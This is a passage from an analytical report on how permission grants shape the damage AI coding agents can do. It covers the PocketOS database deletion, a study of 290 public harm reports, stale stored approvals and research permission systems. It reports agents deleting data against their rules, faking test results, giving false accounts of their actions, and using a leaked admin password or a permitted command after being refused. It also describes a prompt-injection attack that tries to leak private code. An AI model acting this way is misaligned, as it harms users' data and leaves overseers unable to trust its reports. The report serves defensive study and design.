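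Railway's response supports the main points of his story. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that the token covered everything in the account. He also explains that nobody could cancel the deletion because Railway erased volumes at once when a program deleted them through the API, whereas it waited 48 hours when a customer deleted them in the web dashboard. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee tells another customer the same thing about a volume deleted on 13 April.

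The two accounts differ on whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane writes that Railway did not let customers restrict a token to particular operations, environments or resources. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. A project token could still have deleted the database if it covered the production environment. Neither disputes that a token created for adding and removing web domains could delete a production volume.

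They also disagree about the backups. Abdelwahab writes that the API request made the customer's backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site whether or not the customer has set any up. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API too.

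The agent relied on two separate grants. One was the harness's permission to run commands, and Crane does not say whether he had set Cursor to run them without approval. The other was the token, a standing permission that PocketOS had created for a harmless purpose and left on the disk. It still worked when an agent doing a different job used it. Cursor's approval rules might have stopped the request from leaving the computer. Once Railway received it, only a narrower scope on the token or a delay at Railway could have saved the volume.

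Crane relies heavily on a message the agent wrote when asked to explain itself. In it, the agent admitted breaking the safety rules in its instructions and said it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That may be right, but a model asked to explain an action afterward can give a plausible account whether or not it describes what led to the action. The deletion request, which Crane and Railway both published, is stronger evidence.

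### What 290 public reports show

Well-known incidents tend to be dramatic, but Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, that give a broader view. Of these, 205 were issues filed on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). Claude Code was the subject of 97 reports, Codex of 61 and Cursor of 37. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

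The researchers classed 158 reports as incidents, with confirmed harm, and 49 as exploits, in which someone had demonstrated a way to attack. The remaining 83 described a weakness without demonstrating any effect. The researchers first read 100 reports by hand and defined categories for impact and cause. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and they used its labels to check their first 100 and as a draft for the rest. They reviewed the agent's work by hand and refined the definitions during the review. Their description of the method includes no rate of agreement between independent readers, so small differences between categories deserve little weight.

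The impact figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row of the table leaves out reports that lack the relevant information.

| Question | What the reports described |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote to files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Did the harm extend outside the project? | Yes in 42%: system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13% |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68%, recognised the harm and apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
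| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, only in part 17%, not at all 23% |

Harmful writes were slightly more common than deletions, though deletions get more press coverage. Agents replaced working code with placeholders, emptied files and overwrote real data with generated data. A folder can look intact after this kind of damage because every file is still there under its usual name. In the Reports folder, a missing report would be easier to spot than one in which the agent had changed a column of figures.

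The agent's messages were a poor warning of harm. In one report, immediately after erasing a file, it announced that no problems had occurred. In others, it faked test results or made up steps for recovering the data. In the cases where the agent's reaction was known, a user who relied on its closing message would have missed most of the harm.

In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, the user could not fully reverse the loss. These losses included personal files without a backup and work not yet committed to Git. A leaked secret is different because restoring the file that contained it doesn't undo the leak. The owner can replace a stolen key, but has to know about the theft first.

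Zhong and colleagues then looked for causes in all 290 reports and found that the model contributed to 168, the harness to 218 and the user to 105. These numbers add up to far more than 290 because most failures had more than one cause. For example, a failure would count against all three if the model wrote a faulty deletion command, the harness's filter did not flag it as dangerous, and the user had turned off approval prompts.

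The most common model failure, found in 76 reports, was pursuing the wrong goal. For example, agents deleted files that users had asked them to archive or rename. In 27 reports, the model chose a suitable action but used the tool incorrectly, often with equally severe results. In one case, a command with malformed quotation marks wiped an entire drive.

In the harness, existing safeguards failed in 147 reports and fixed policies suited the task badly in 130, with some overlap. Some policies were too loose, such as those that allowed every write in the project, while others were so strict that users turned them off. Sandboxes contributed to the problem in 41 reports, partly because they blocked legitimate work such as running tests. Repeated offers to rerun a command outside the sandbox also pushed users to disable it.

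Users contributed mostly through how they approved actions. In 80 reports the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt did not give enough information for a sound decision. One prompt, for example, showed only the command `python3 setup.py` and not the script's contents. Calling approval a user failure when the prompt gave too little information is a little harsh, since a careful person could have given the same answer.

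The harness has the largest total, but this does not show that harnesses do more harm than models. A safeguard counts as a cause when it fails to stop something, so several safeguards can be counted as causes of one bad command. Zhong and colleagues also built a filesystem that lets users review and undo an agent's changes, and their categories emphasize the gaps it was designed to fill. A researcher trying to train better models might have divided the same reports differently.

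### How often such failures happen

Public reports cannot show how often agents cause harm, because people don't file GitHub issues about sessions in which nothing went wrong. The 158 confirmed incidents in about two years would be a tiny number among millions of users if everyone who suffered harm had reported it, but nobody knows what share did.

The same gap rules out comparisons between products. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Microsoft's Copilot in 28, but the difference could reflect how many people use each one, what they use it for, or how easily they can file a public complaint. The gap also rules out a direct comparison between standing and per-action permission. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%. That figure could be reassuring if far more than 28% of agent work runs with automatic approval, but it is alarming if far less does.

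The 40% figure for cases with lasting loss is probably too high for failures in general, because people who restore a lost file in a minute have little reason to write about it. Leaks are probably undercounted, because a victim may never find out. All the cases in which the affected user stayed unaware came from security researchers, who had gone looking for them. Of the 207 cases behind the impact figures, 49 were demonstrated attacks, which reflect what researchers chose to test as well as what happens to ordinary users.

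Programmers are also overrepresented in the sources, since seven in ten reports came from GitHub, where someone who loses lecture notes or family photographs is less likely to file an issue. Programmers are more likely to use Git, which makes recovery easier, but they also let agents run more complicated commands. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

People can also blame an agent for damage it didn't cause. One developer publicly accused Claude Code of repeatedly discarding unsaved changes, then traced the fault to a separate tool of their own running on the same machine. Most reports are one person's reconstruction of events after a loss, sometimes made with the agent's help, and the agent may have destroyed some of the evidence.

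The collection ends in March 2026, before the PocketOS deletion and the autumn cases. Those later cases are evidence that newer models can still delete the wrong files, but not that they do so more or less often than older ones. Companies that make harnesses could better estimate a rate, because they could count sessions and tool calls. They would also need to know which deletions the user wanted, which a log of commands does not record.

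## How the grant sets the size of the damage

A permission can change how often an agent does damage, how much damage it does, or both. A little notation keeps the two apart.

Let G be the grant state, meaning all permissions in force at a given moment, and let A(G) be the set of actions the agent can take under G without a new decision. If an agent has standing permission to move and rename files in Reports, A(G) contains every possible move and rename in that folder, including mistaken ones.

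When an agent with a standing grant fails, it can run any sequence of actions from A(G) until somebody or something stops it. Write L for the loss that a sequence causes, r for the number of actions the agent can run per second, and t for the seconds before it stops. The damage ceiling is then:

D(G) = the largest L(a₁, …, aₙ), where every aᵢ belongs to A(G) and n is at most r × t

Removing actions from A(G) therefore cannot raise the ceiling, and it lowers it only if every worst sequence used a removed action.

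Under per-action permission, each action has to pass a check before it runs. If the agent proposes h harmful actions and the check catches a share c of them, the expected number that get through is h × (1 − c). The check does much less to limit the worst possible damage, because as long as c is below 1, a reviewer might approve any action the agent can propose, including the most harmful one.

Wei and Xiong prove a related result about prompt injection. Text from an untrusted source can influence which of a grant's permitted effects occur, but it cannot add new ones. For example, if the grant allows an agent to send a summary only to Alice, a planted instruction to copy in Bob fails, but if the grant names both, the instruction can cause the agent to send the summary to Bob. The proof assumes that every effect passes through a checkpoint and that the system has an accurate description of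 what each call can do. The second assumption often fails for shell commands.

### An example with 200,000 files

The following numbers are illustrative. An agent takes 1,000 actions while sorting a folder, and one of them is harmful because it deletes every file the grant covers. The user's account can change 200,000 files, but the job needs only 500. The two catch rates come from research on human approval, discussed later.

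| Check on each action | Harmful actions expected to get through | Expected loss, grant of 200,000 files | Expected loss, grant of 500 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 200,000 | 500 |
| Catches 13.6% | 0.864 | 172,800 | 432 |
| Catches 89% | 0.11 | 22,000 | 55 |

The better check cuts the expected loss about ninefold, while narrowing the grant cuts both the expected loss and the maximum loss 400-fold, whatever the catch rate. A check on the broad grant would have to catch 99.75% of harmful actions to match the expected loss of the narrow grant with no check. Even then, a harmful action that the check missed would delete 200,000 files.

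The chance that a check misses at least one harmful action also grows with the number of harmful actions the agent proposes. If an agent proposes ten over several months and the check catches each with a probability of 89%, there is a 69% chance that at least one gets through. This assumes the ten decisions are independent, but a reviewer who has approved one misleading request may be more likely to approve another like it.

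Wei and Xiong propose an index of a grant's excess, roughly the share of its permitted effects that the job did not need. If permission to change each file counts as one effect, the job did not need 199,500 of the broad grant's 200,000 effects, for a score of 99.75%. The catch rate needed to make up for this excess is also 99.75%.

The example favours scope over checks because it assumes that the harmful action destroys everything in the grant. If the agent instead overwrites a report it needed to edit, narrowing the grant to 500 files makes no difference, while the better check still has an 89% chance of stopping it. Such cases are common. In 58% of reports of harm that Zhong and colleagues could classify by location, the damage stayed inside the project. File counts are also a crude measure of loss, since one unfinished thesis can matter more than 100,000 temporary files.

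### How long the grant lasts

A permission that lasts a year covers more tasks than one that lasts an hour, so a failure is more likely to happen while it is in force. The longer permission also raises the maximum damage if the damage accumulates. For example, if an agent corrupts one figure in each report it opens, the damage grows until the permission expires or someone notices. But erasing a folder takes only a second, so an agent could do the same damage under an hour's permission as under a year's.

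Per-task limits have a similar weakness. Wei and Xiong point out that someone can split a job into many tasks, each with a fresh allowance. With a limit of $50 per task, an agent could spend $1,000 over twenty tasks unless there is also a limit on the total.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose deducting units from a slowly refilling budget for each minute an agent holds authority above a small baseline. Write access uses more units than read access. When the budget runs out, the system withdraws everything above the baseline. In their worked example, an agent repairing a failed software build reads the code first, asks for write access six minutes later, and gives up both permissions after another six minutes. This uses 93 units, compared with 240 for holding both permissions for 20 minutes from the start.

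The budget caps how much authority an agent can hold over time. The paper acknowledges that this "limits exposure rather than harm", because an agent can disclose a secret in seconds. It recommends requiring separate approval for each use of any power whose misuse can't be reversed, or banning that power outright.

### One approved command

The claim that the type of grant determines the blast radius is hardest to defend when a single command deletes everything within reach. Suppose a user has given no standing permissions, so A(G) is empty and the agent can do nothing without approval. The agent proposes a script that is meant to remove old drafts but contains a bad path, and the user approves it. Asking first made the loss less likely, but that one approval can allow as much damage as standing permission to run any command.

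The PocketOS deletion, a single request to Railway, came close to this case. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that no human approved the deletion. An approval prompt might have prevented the deletion, but a reviewer who thought the request affected only the test environment would have approved it, and the loss would have been the same.

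*CRITICAL BUG*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, describes a similar failure with Google's coding agent, Antigravity. According to the post, the agent misread the path of a project folder and ran a clean-up command on the whole C: drive. It did not ask first, because automatic execution was on by default. The account is unverified, but if it is accurate, an approval prompt would have had a fair chance of helping, since the command probably named the drive. If the user had approved the command anyway, the whole drive would still have been at risk.

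The scope of the permissions therefore sets the blast radius, as long as that scope is taken to include every credential the agent can use. The choice between standing and per-action permission does not set it on its own. Per-action permission can also reduce the size of a loss if the harness limits how much one approval covers. If no approval can delete more than 20 files, losing 200,000 files takes at least 10,000 mistaken approvals, but legitimate bulk work also needs far more prompts.

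### Narrowing the grant in the right place

An experiment with working databases shows that a narrower grant can still leave the worst actions available. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small language models routine jobs with hidden hazards. One job was to free up disk space, and another was to summarise support notes, one of which contained a planted instruction. The models did each job both with the access that a new installation provides and with a restricted account based mostly on the database makers' guidance.

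The table shows how many of 432 trials permanently destroyed original records that the researchers had marked as protected.

| Database | Default access | Restricted account |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 21 | 21 |
| MySQL | 31 | 29 |
| OpenSearch | 14 | 13 |
| Valkey | 48 | 0 |
| Kafka | 14 | 0 |

On PostgreSQL and MySQL, the restricted account could not delete a table, but it could still delete every row in one, so the restriction did not lower the maximum number of records an agent could delete. In the disk-space job, some agents tried to delete or empty a table, were refused, and then deleted rows from the same table with a permitted command. This happened in 6 of 36 paired trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. On Valkey, nearly all the losses came from commands that empty a whole database, and the restricted account could not run those commands.

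Kaya and colleagues chose this way of counting after they had seen the results. Their original measure also counted the loss of a backup copy of the orders table, and by that measure the restricted account reduced the number of PostgreSQL trials with losses from 59 to 22. Valkey's default figure is probably high because every connection started in the production data, so some commands meant for test data emptied production instead. Each database had only about a dozen independent jobs, too few to establish the difference for any single database. The explanation is better supported than the exact numbers because the logs show which commands destroyed the records.

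### Speed, and damage that adds up

The formula for the ceiling includes the time before somebody intervenes, and people react slowly compared with a script. The 103-second deletion described earlier removed an average of about 540 files a second. At that rate, a user who took ten seconds to notice and stop the script would lose about 5,400 files. If a single request does all the damage, the user has no chance to stop it partway.

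In the simple model, each action is also either harmful or harmless, but actions that are acceptable individually can be ruinous together. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company was willing to risk losing $250,000 in a trading day. A price alert then gave all the agents a reason to buy at once. Every order passed its check, yet the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. With ten agents it stayed within the limit, and with 1,000 it reached 48 times the limit.

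No order broke a rule, so better checks on individual orders would not have helped. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler instead keep one running total for the whole company. Before an order goes out, the system adds a cautious estimate of the money the company could not get back, and it refuses the order if the total would exceed the limit. This kept every run within the limit, but it let through only 14% of the orders the price alert set off. It also fails if the estimates are wrong.

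An emergency stop was less effective. When the simulation halted all agents once recorded losses reached the limit, the final loss was 1.03 times the limit with instant information and 2.2 times the limit when information was delayed by 50 time steps. The multiples depend on the settings Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose, but the weakness is general. Similarly, someone who approves three hundred small edits one by one doesn't see their total effect.

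### Damage that nobody can undo

Two deletions of the same size can have different consequences if only one set of files has a backup. In the trials by Kaya and colleagues, agents with default access to the database Cassandra destroyed protected records in 62 of 432 cases, and Cassandra's automatic snapshots restored the records every time. L should therefore measure the loss that remains after recovery.

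*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for reversing an action exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state, so a disclosure cannot be reversed exactly.

Two researchers sorted 536 agent tools into five classes by how far the tools' effects can be undone. Of the 203 tools outside the mildest class, 115 were in the most severe. These labels are drafts, and when one of the researchers reviewed a sample with AI assistance, the new ratings matched the draft for 75 of 148 tools and were more severe for 67.

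Wei and Xiong would choose the kind of grant based on whether an action can be reversed. A standing permission could cover reading and any change that someone can reverse, while payments, disclosures and physical actions would need human approval each time. This would reserve people's attention for the actions where a mistake would do the most harm.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, combine irreversibility with two other kinds of impact in one measure of risk:

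R = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, spread)

Confidentiality is how sensitive the data is, irreversibility is how hard it would be to restore the earlier state, and spread is how far the effects could reach into other systems. Taking the maximum of the three scores prevents a low score from offsetting a high one. For example, uploading a confidential report to a public website might score 0.9 for confidentiality, 0.9 for irreversibility and 0.1 for spread. The maximum is 0.9, while the average is only 0.63.

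The measure deliberately leaves out likelihood. Shi and colleagues compare the measure with a separate score for how far the system can trust the agent's information and plan. If trust is high enough relative to risk, the action runs. If the margin is small, a person decides, and if it is smaller still, the system refuses.

The researchers apply this to an agent on a Chinese smartphone that tried to buy tickets by tapping the screen faster than any human could. Payment and messaging services took it for a bot and froze users' accounts. The phone's permission covered tapping but set no limit on speed. With the researchers' own estimates for each score, trust divided by risk comes to 0.2, below their threshold of 1.2, so the system would have blocked the taps.

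### Grants that are dangerous together

Scoring each action separately misses what several permissions allow in combination. An agent cannot leak a report if it can read the Reports folder but has no way to send anything out, or if it can use the web but has seen nothing private. An agent with both permissions can publish every report in the folder, so the maximum damage with both is far greater than the sum of the maximums for each alone.

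Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa's design lets an agent have any two of the following in a session, but never all three: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and the ability to communicate with or change something outside. Access to sensitive data still counts after the permission expires, because what the agent read remains in its context.

In a simulated attack that illustrates the rule, a public comment tells a coding agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent obtains read access to eight private code repositories before its budget runs out. The rule blocks both of its attempts to publish, including one made after its read access has ended. The rule would also block a user who wanted to move private code into a public project, so the owner would have to make an exception. It also depends on correct labels, since a tool wrongly marked as having no outside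 connection would let the agent hold all three.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a simpler version on recordings of 2,158 agent runs. Once an agent has read data in a session, their guard asks for approval before the agent sends anything to a destination that isn't on an approved list. They could identify the action that did the harm in 29 successful attacks. The guard would have asked for approval of that action in all 29, while a rule that only separated reading from writing would have asked in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard raised the number of approval requests from 1,895 to 1,904.

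All 11 extra catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, which is reasonable because a web address can itself carry data. The recordings came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and cannot show whether a person would have refused the requests.

### Whether agents use authority they do not need

An overly broad grant would matter less if agents always chose the narrowest tool for the job. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether they do, using 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it. Three were ordinary, and three had wider access or bypassed a safeguard. In one task, an agent had to record an employee's new manager and could either use the normal personnel system or write directly to the employee database.

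At first, the ordinary tools returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if, within five turns, the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of the tasks.

Most of these agents tried an ordinary tool before a powerful one. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, confirmed the pattern when they reran all 544 tasks in October. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, used a powerful tool in 8.1% of tasks with the errors turned off and in 56.6% with them on.

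The table compares the two studies for the seven models both tested. The last column shows the effect of telling the agent to prefer the least privilege and labelling each tool with its privilege level.

| Model | Over-privileged choice, original study | Over-privileged choice, rerun | Powerful tool at any point, rerun | Powerful tool at any point, with instruction and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
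| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% | 2.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% | 63.4% |

The original measure misses many unnecessary uses of powerful tools. Kimi K2.5 often tried each ordinary tool once and then switched to a powerful one, although retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. Low rates can also be misleading. In the rerun without instructions or labels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually reported the errors and stopped, so it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to an error by calling a tool that did not exist, which may explain part of the gap between its two results.

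The instruction and labels reduced the use of powerful tools in every model, but four of the seven still used one in more than a third of the tasks. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably help either. Yang and colleagues found that such training cut one small model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. These measures change how likely an agent is to use a powerful tool, but the maximum damage it could do stays the same until someone removes the tool.

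Both studies used simulated tools. The powerful tools always worked, while the ordinary ones failed at first, a pattern that is probably less common in practice. Newer models have replaced those tested, so current rates may differ. Using a powerful tool makes any mistake more harmful, but it is not damage in itself.

Kaya and colleagues tested agents in working databases and left an administrator's password in a table that the restricted accounts could read. Agents used it to go beyond their assigned access in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request. On MongoDB, the only loss of original records under the restricted account came from an agent that used the password to delete an entire database, which its own account had no permission to do.

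## How stored approvals accumulate, go stale and can be made to expire

The grant state G, all the permissions in force at a given moment, usually widens over time because every "yes, and don't ask again" adds an allow rule. Most allow rules have no end date, so A(G), the set of actions the agent can take without a new decision, grows until somebody removes a rule. A person who starts out approving each action can, within a few weeks, have an agent that rarely asks for approval.

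### From single answers to standing permission

Suppose that on Monday the person with the Reports folder permanently approves a command that lists files, on Tuesday one that renames them, and on Wednesday a Python script. Each approval is sensible on its own. But if Wednesday's rule covers `python3` followed by anything, it makes the other two redundant, because a Python program can list, rename, delete or upload whatever the account can reach.

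Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic says 5% had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node. It calls the interpreter rules "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode, which skips almost every check. 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

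Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that lets the agent run anything. If they are shares of those who had written a rule, about 24% of all active users had such a rule. Either way, many people who appeared to be approving actions one at a time had already approved most of what an agent could do.

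The share was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. It would probably rise somewhat even if nobody's habits changed, because a rule written in March still counts in June. Anthropic published the figures to argue for replacing prompts with a model's review, so it had a reason to make prompts look bad. A count of rules also doesn't show how often agents used them. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules but doesn't delete them.

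Apache Magpie built *permission-audit*, a tool for checking saved permissions, because of this drift. According to its documentation, people add a broad rule "just for this session" and then forget it. The sample output shows a settings file with 215 allow rules. One of them effectively allows any code to run, and few people would find it by reading the list.

In *Learning In Public*, Nadel, a web developer who was still learning Claude Code, describes approving commands too freely and then asking the agent to clean up its own list of permissions. In just over a minute, it cut the list from 41 entries to 15. A shorter list can still permit more, since a wildcard that replaces ten exact commands also allows any other command that matches it. It also seems unwise to let an agent choose which of its own permissions to keep unless a person reads the result.

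### How fast permissions build up

Zhang and colleagues measured the build-up in the four products that store reusable allow rules. Write M(G, a) for the harness's decision on action a when the stored approvals are G. G₀ is a fresh installation with no stored approvals, and Gₕ is the same installation after h ordinary tasks. Their measure is:

CHE(h) = Pr[ M(Gₕ, a) = allow, given that M(G₀, a) ≠ allow ]

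Conditional history exposure (CHE) is the share of actions that would have needed approval on the first day but run without a prompt after h tasks. It excludes actions that never needed approval, so it counts only those that stored approvals now let through. The researchers took the tasks from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line jobs, and tested the rules on actions from tasks that had not produced the approvals.

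In Goose, the share reached 1.00 after a single task because one approval covers the whole shell tool. In Gemini CLI, which stores the program's name, it rose from 0.12 after one task to 0.44 after two and 0.84 after 64. It grew much more slowly in Codex and OpenCode, which have narrower rules. After 64 tasks it was 0.12 in Codex and 0.11 in OpenCode, or about one in eight or nine actions that had once needed a decision.

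The similar results for Codex and OpenCode are a little surprising, because Codex stores the start of a command while OpenCode, in Zhang and colleagues' reading, stores the exact command. The researchers conclude that the growth depends on both the width of each rule and how much future work resembles past work. Terminal-Bench jobs vary a good deal, whereas someone who works on one project all year reruns the same few commands. The share could therefore be higher in daily use, although the user would have meant to allow many of those repeats.

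*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, describes OpenCode differently. It found that "always allow" saves a wider pattern, such as every `git commit` command, and that a built-in dictionary of about 130 commands determines how wide. It also found a second, newer permission engine that saves approvals in a database. The two studies may have looked at different versions or parts of the program. If users get the wider patterns, the figure of 0.11 is too low.

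All these figures are based on the assumption that approvals become stored rules. A user who only answered with a plain "yes" would accumulate no rules but would have to answer many more prompts.

How broadly the rules apply affects security as well as tidiness. Zhang and colleagues tested attacks that relied on old approvals. The attacks succeeded less often as the harness matched stored approvals more narrowly, and none succeeded when an approval counted only for the task in which the user gave it.

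### How an approval goes stale

An approval that was right when the user gave it can be wrong a month later. Sometimes the reason for it has ended, as when the user let the agent move files to tidy the Reports folder and the rule is still there after the folder is tidy. In other cases the facts behind the approval have changed, as when the agent rewrites `runner.py` after the user has approved running it.

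Zhang and colleagues attribute both to the information the harness discards. A person approving an action knows the task and roughly what the files contain, but the stored rule usually keeps only part of the command's text.

Programmers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. A program checks something, the thing changes, and the program acts on the old result. The gap may last a few thousandths of a second in ordinary software, but it can last months with a stored approval.

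The problem is worse for agents that run on a schedule. They start with nobody present, so they rely on stored approvals for every action that would otherwise need a prompt. If an old approval allows an action that the person who granted it didn't foresee, nobody is watching when it happens.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) treats permissions as one kind of lasting state that an agent carries from task to task, alongside its memories, saved credentials and open commitments. Its review of 435 works found that researchers had paid more attention to how agents accumulate and retrieve such state than to how they give it up. Its questions about any stored item are where it came from, who may use it, and whether anyone can revise it or undo its effects. A typical allow rule records little about its origin. In Claude Code, it is a line of text that names a tool and a pattern,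 but not when the user approved it or for which job. Someone reviewing 215 such lines has to guess which ones are still needed.

For now, stored approvals mostly last until a person deletes them by hand. Claude Code's `/permissions` command lists every rule and the file it comes from, and according to Anthropic a deletion takes effect from the agent's next tool call. Fuchsia, Google's operating-system project, gives its developers one command that removes every agent permission created by the project's setup tool and another that restores an earlier set. The reset doesn't remove rules that developers added themselves, which are the most likely to have accumulated unnoticed.

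### When agents pass permissions on

Deleting a rule is simple when one agent on one computer uses it, but harder when agents pass permissions to other agents, because someone then has to work out which of those permissions to revoke too.

*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which two agents can both export data. In the first, a company gives agent 1 permission, and agent 1 passes it to agent 2. In the second, the company has also given agent 2 permission directly. When the company withdraws agent 1's permission, agent 2 should lose access in the first case and keep it in the second. A list of who can currently do what is the same in both cases, so the company can't tell from it whether agent 2 should keep access.

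Choi and colleagues prove that N agents can have at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) histories that agree completely on who can pass access to whom, yet require different decisions after some later withdrawal. Two agents give two such histories, as in the example. For ten agents the exponent is 45, so the system must preserve at least 45 yes-or-no facts that the list of current access leaves out. These take very little space to store, as long as something records who granted what to whom at the time.

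Ordinary software should do this job, not the model. The researchers gave four open models short extracts of the events and asked them to decide pairs of cases like the one above, counting a pair only if both answers were right. The models got zero to two of 16 pairs right, but 15 or 16 when the prompt also included a correct decision from a trusted ledger.

### A grant that closes when its reason ends

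A system can issue permissions that end on their own instead of cleaning up old ones later. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools and withdraws each temporary permission once the work it was granted for is finished.

PORTICO starts from a written contract for the task, which lists what the agent may use from the beginning, what it may request later, what it may never touch, and which events end a temporary permission. In the worked example, an agent has to add an optional time limit to one file of a program, `api.py`, and carry the change through to a second, `serialization.py`.

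| Stage | What the agent does | What PORTICO does |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Receives the task | Gives access to `api.py`, its test file and the test command |
| Stray request | Tries to read some packaging notes | Refuses, because the contract puts the notes off limits |
| Request | Asks for access to `serialization.py` | Grants it and issues new handles for the file |
| Use | Reads and edits the file through the handles | Permits both |
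| Closure | Runs the tests, which pass | Withdraws the handles |
| Reuse | Tries an old handle again | Refuses before anything happens to the file |

A handle is a token that stands for one file and one kind of access, much like the capabilities that Hardy favoured for the compiler. The agent can't make its own handles. Each one belongs to a single grant and stops working when that grant closes, even if the agent still has it. The name `serialization.py` remains in the conversation, but the model can't open the file unless PORTICO issues a new handle.

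The system also has to decide who may declare the work finished. PORTICO accepts the result of a test it launched itself, a signal from the program managing the workflow, or an authenticated decision by a person. It ignores messages from the model saying that a step is complete, because otherwise an agent could extend a permission, or reopen a closed one, just by writing such a message.

To isolate the effect of closure, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that never revokes permissions. Both started with the same access and issued the same grants at the same times. In all ten runs, both versions completed the task and stayed within the contract. When the agent then tried to reuse the old permission, PORTICO refused every time, while the other version always allowed it. In six further cases involving attempts to write through an old handle, PORTICO allowed none of the writes and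 the other version allowed all six.

These numbers are very small, and the contrast follows almost directly from the design, since one system deletes the handle and the other keeps it. Santos-Grueiro describes the six scripted writes as a check that the mechanism works as specified. The more informative result is that, in those ten runs, making the permission expire did not hinder the agent's work before closure. The guarantee covers only tool calls that pass through PORTICO. If the agent can open files through a shell that PORTICO doesn't control, it can still do so after the handle expires.

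### What an approval can be attached to

PORTICO ties each permission to one file, one effect and one stage of a task. Other research systems scope permissions differently, and the scope determines what an old approval still allows and how often the agent asks the user for permission.

*Progent* (2025) sets permissions through a policy for the user's current request. At the start of a task, a language model can draft rules that name the permitted tools and restrict what the agent may pass to them, and ordinary code enforces those rules. For "Tidy up my reports folder", the policy might allow moving files within Reports and forbid sending anything over the network. A model can update the policy after a tool call if the result shows that the agent needs something else.

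That flexibility is also a weakness. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that hostile text in a tool result might lead the update step to loosen the rules. Code enforces Progent's policy reliably, but the protection is only as good as the policy, and the same paper describes hand-written policies as prone to error.

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present PAuth, a system that ties permission to the exact operations a task implies. It is a response to OAuth, the standard that most web services use when a person lets one program act on an account held with another. An OAuth permission can allow an agent to make transfers, but it doesn't normally limit the amount or the recipient, so an agent that needs to send $100 to Bob gets permission to send any amount to anybody.

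With PAuth, the user's instruction is itself the approval. Suppose the user writes, "Pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account." Chase's server works out from this sentence that the payment should go to Citi and equal a quarter of the Citi balance. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. A payment of $101, or of $100 to somebody else, needs the user's explicit agreement. When the task ends, no permission is left for a later task to reuse.

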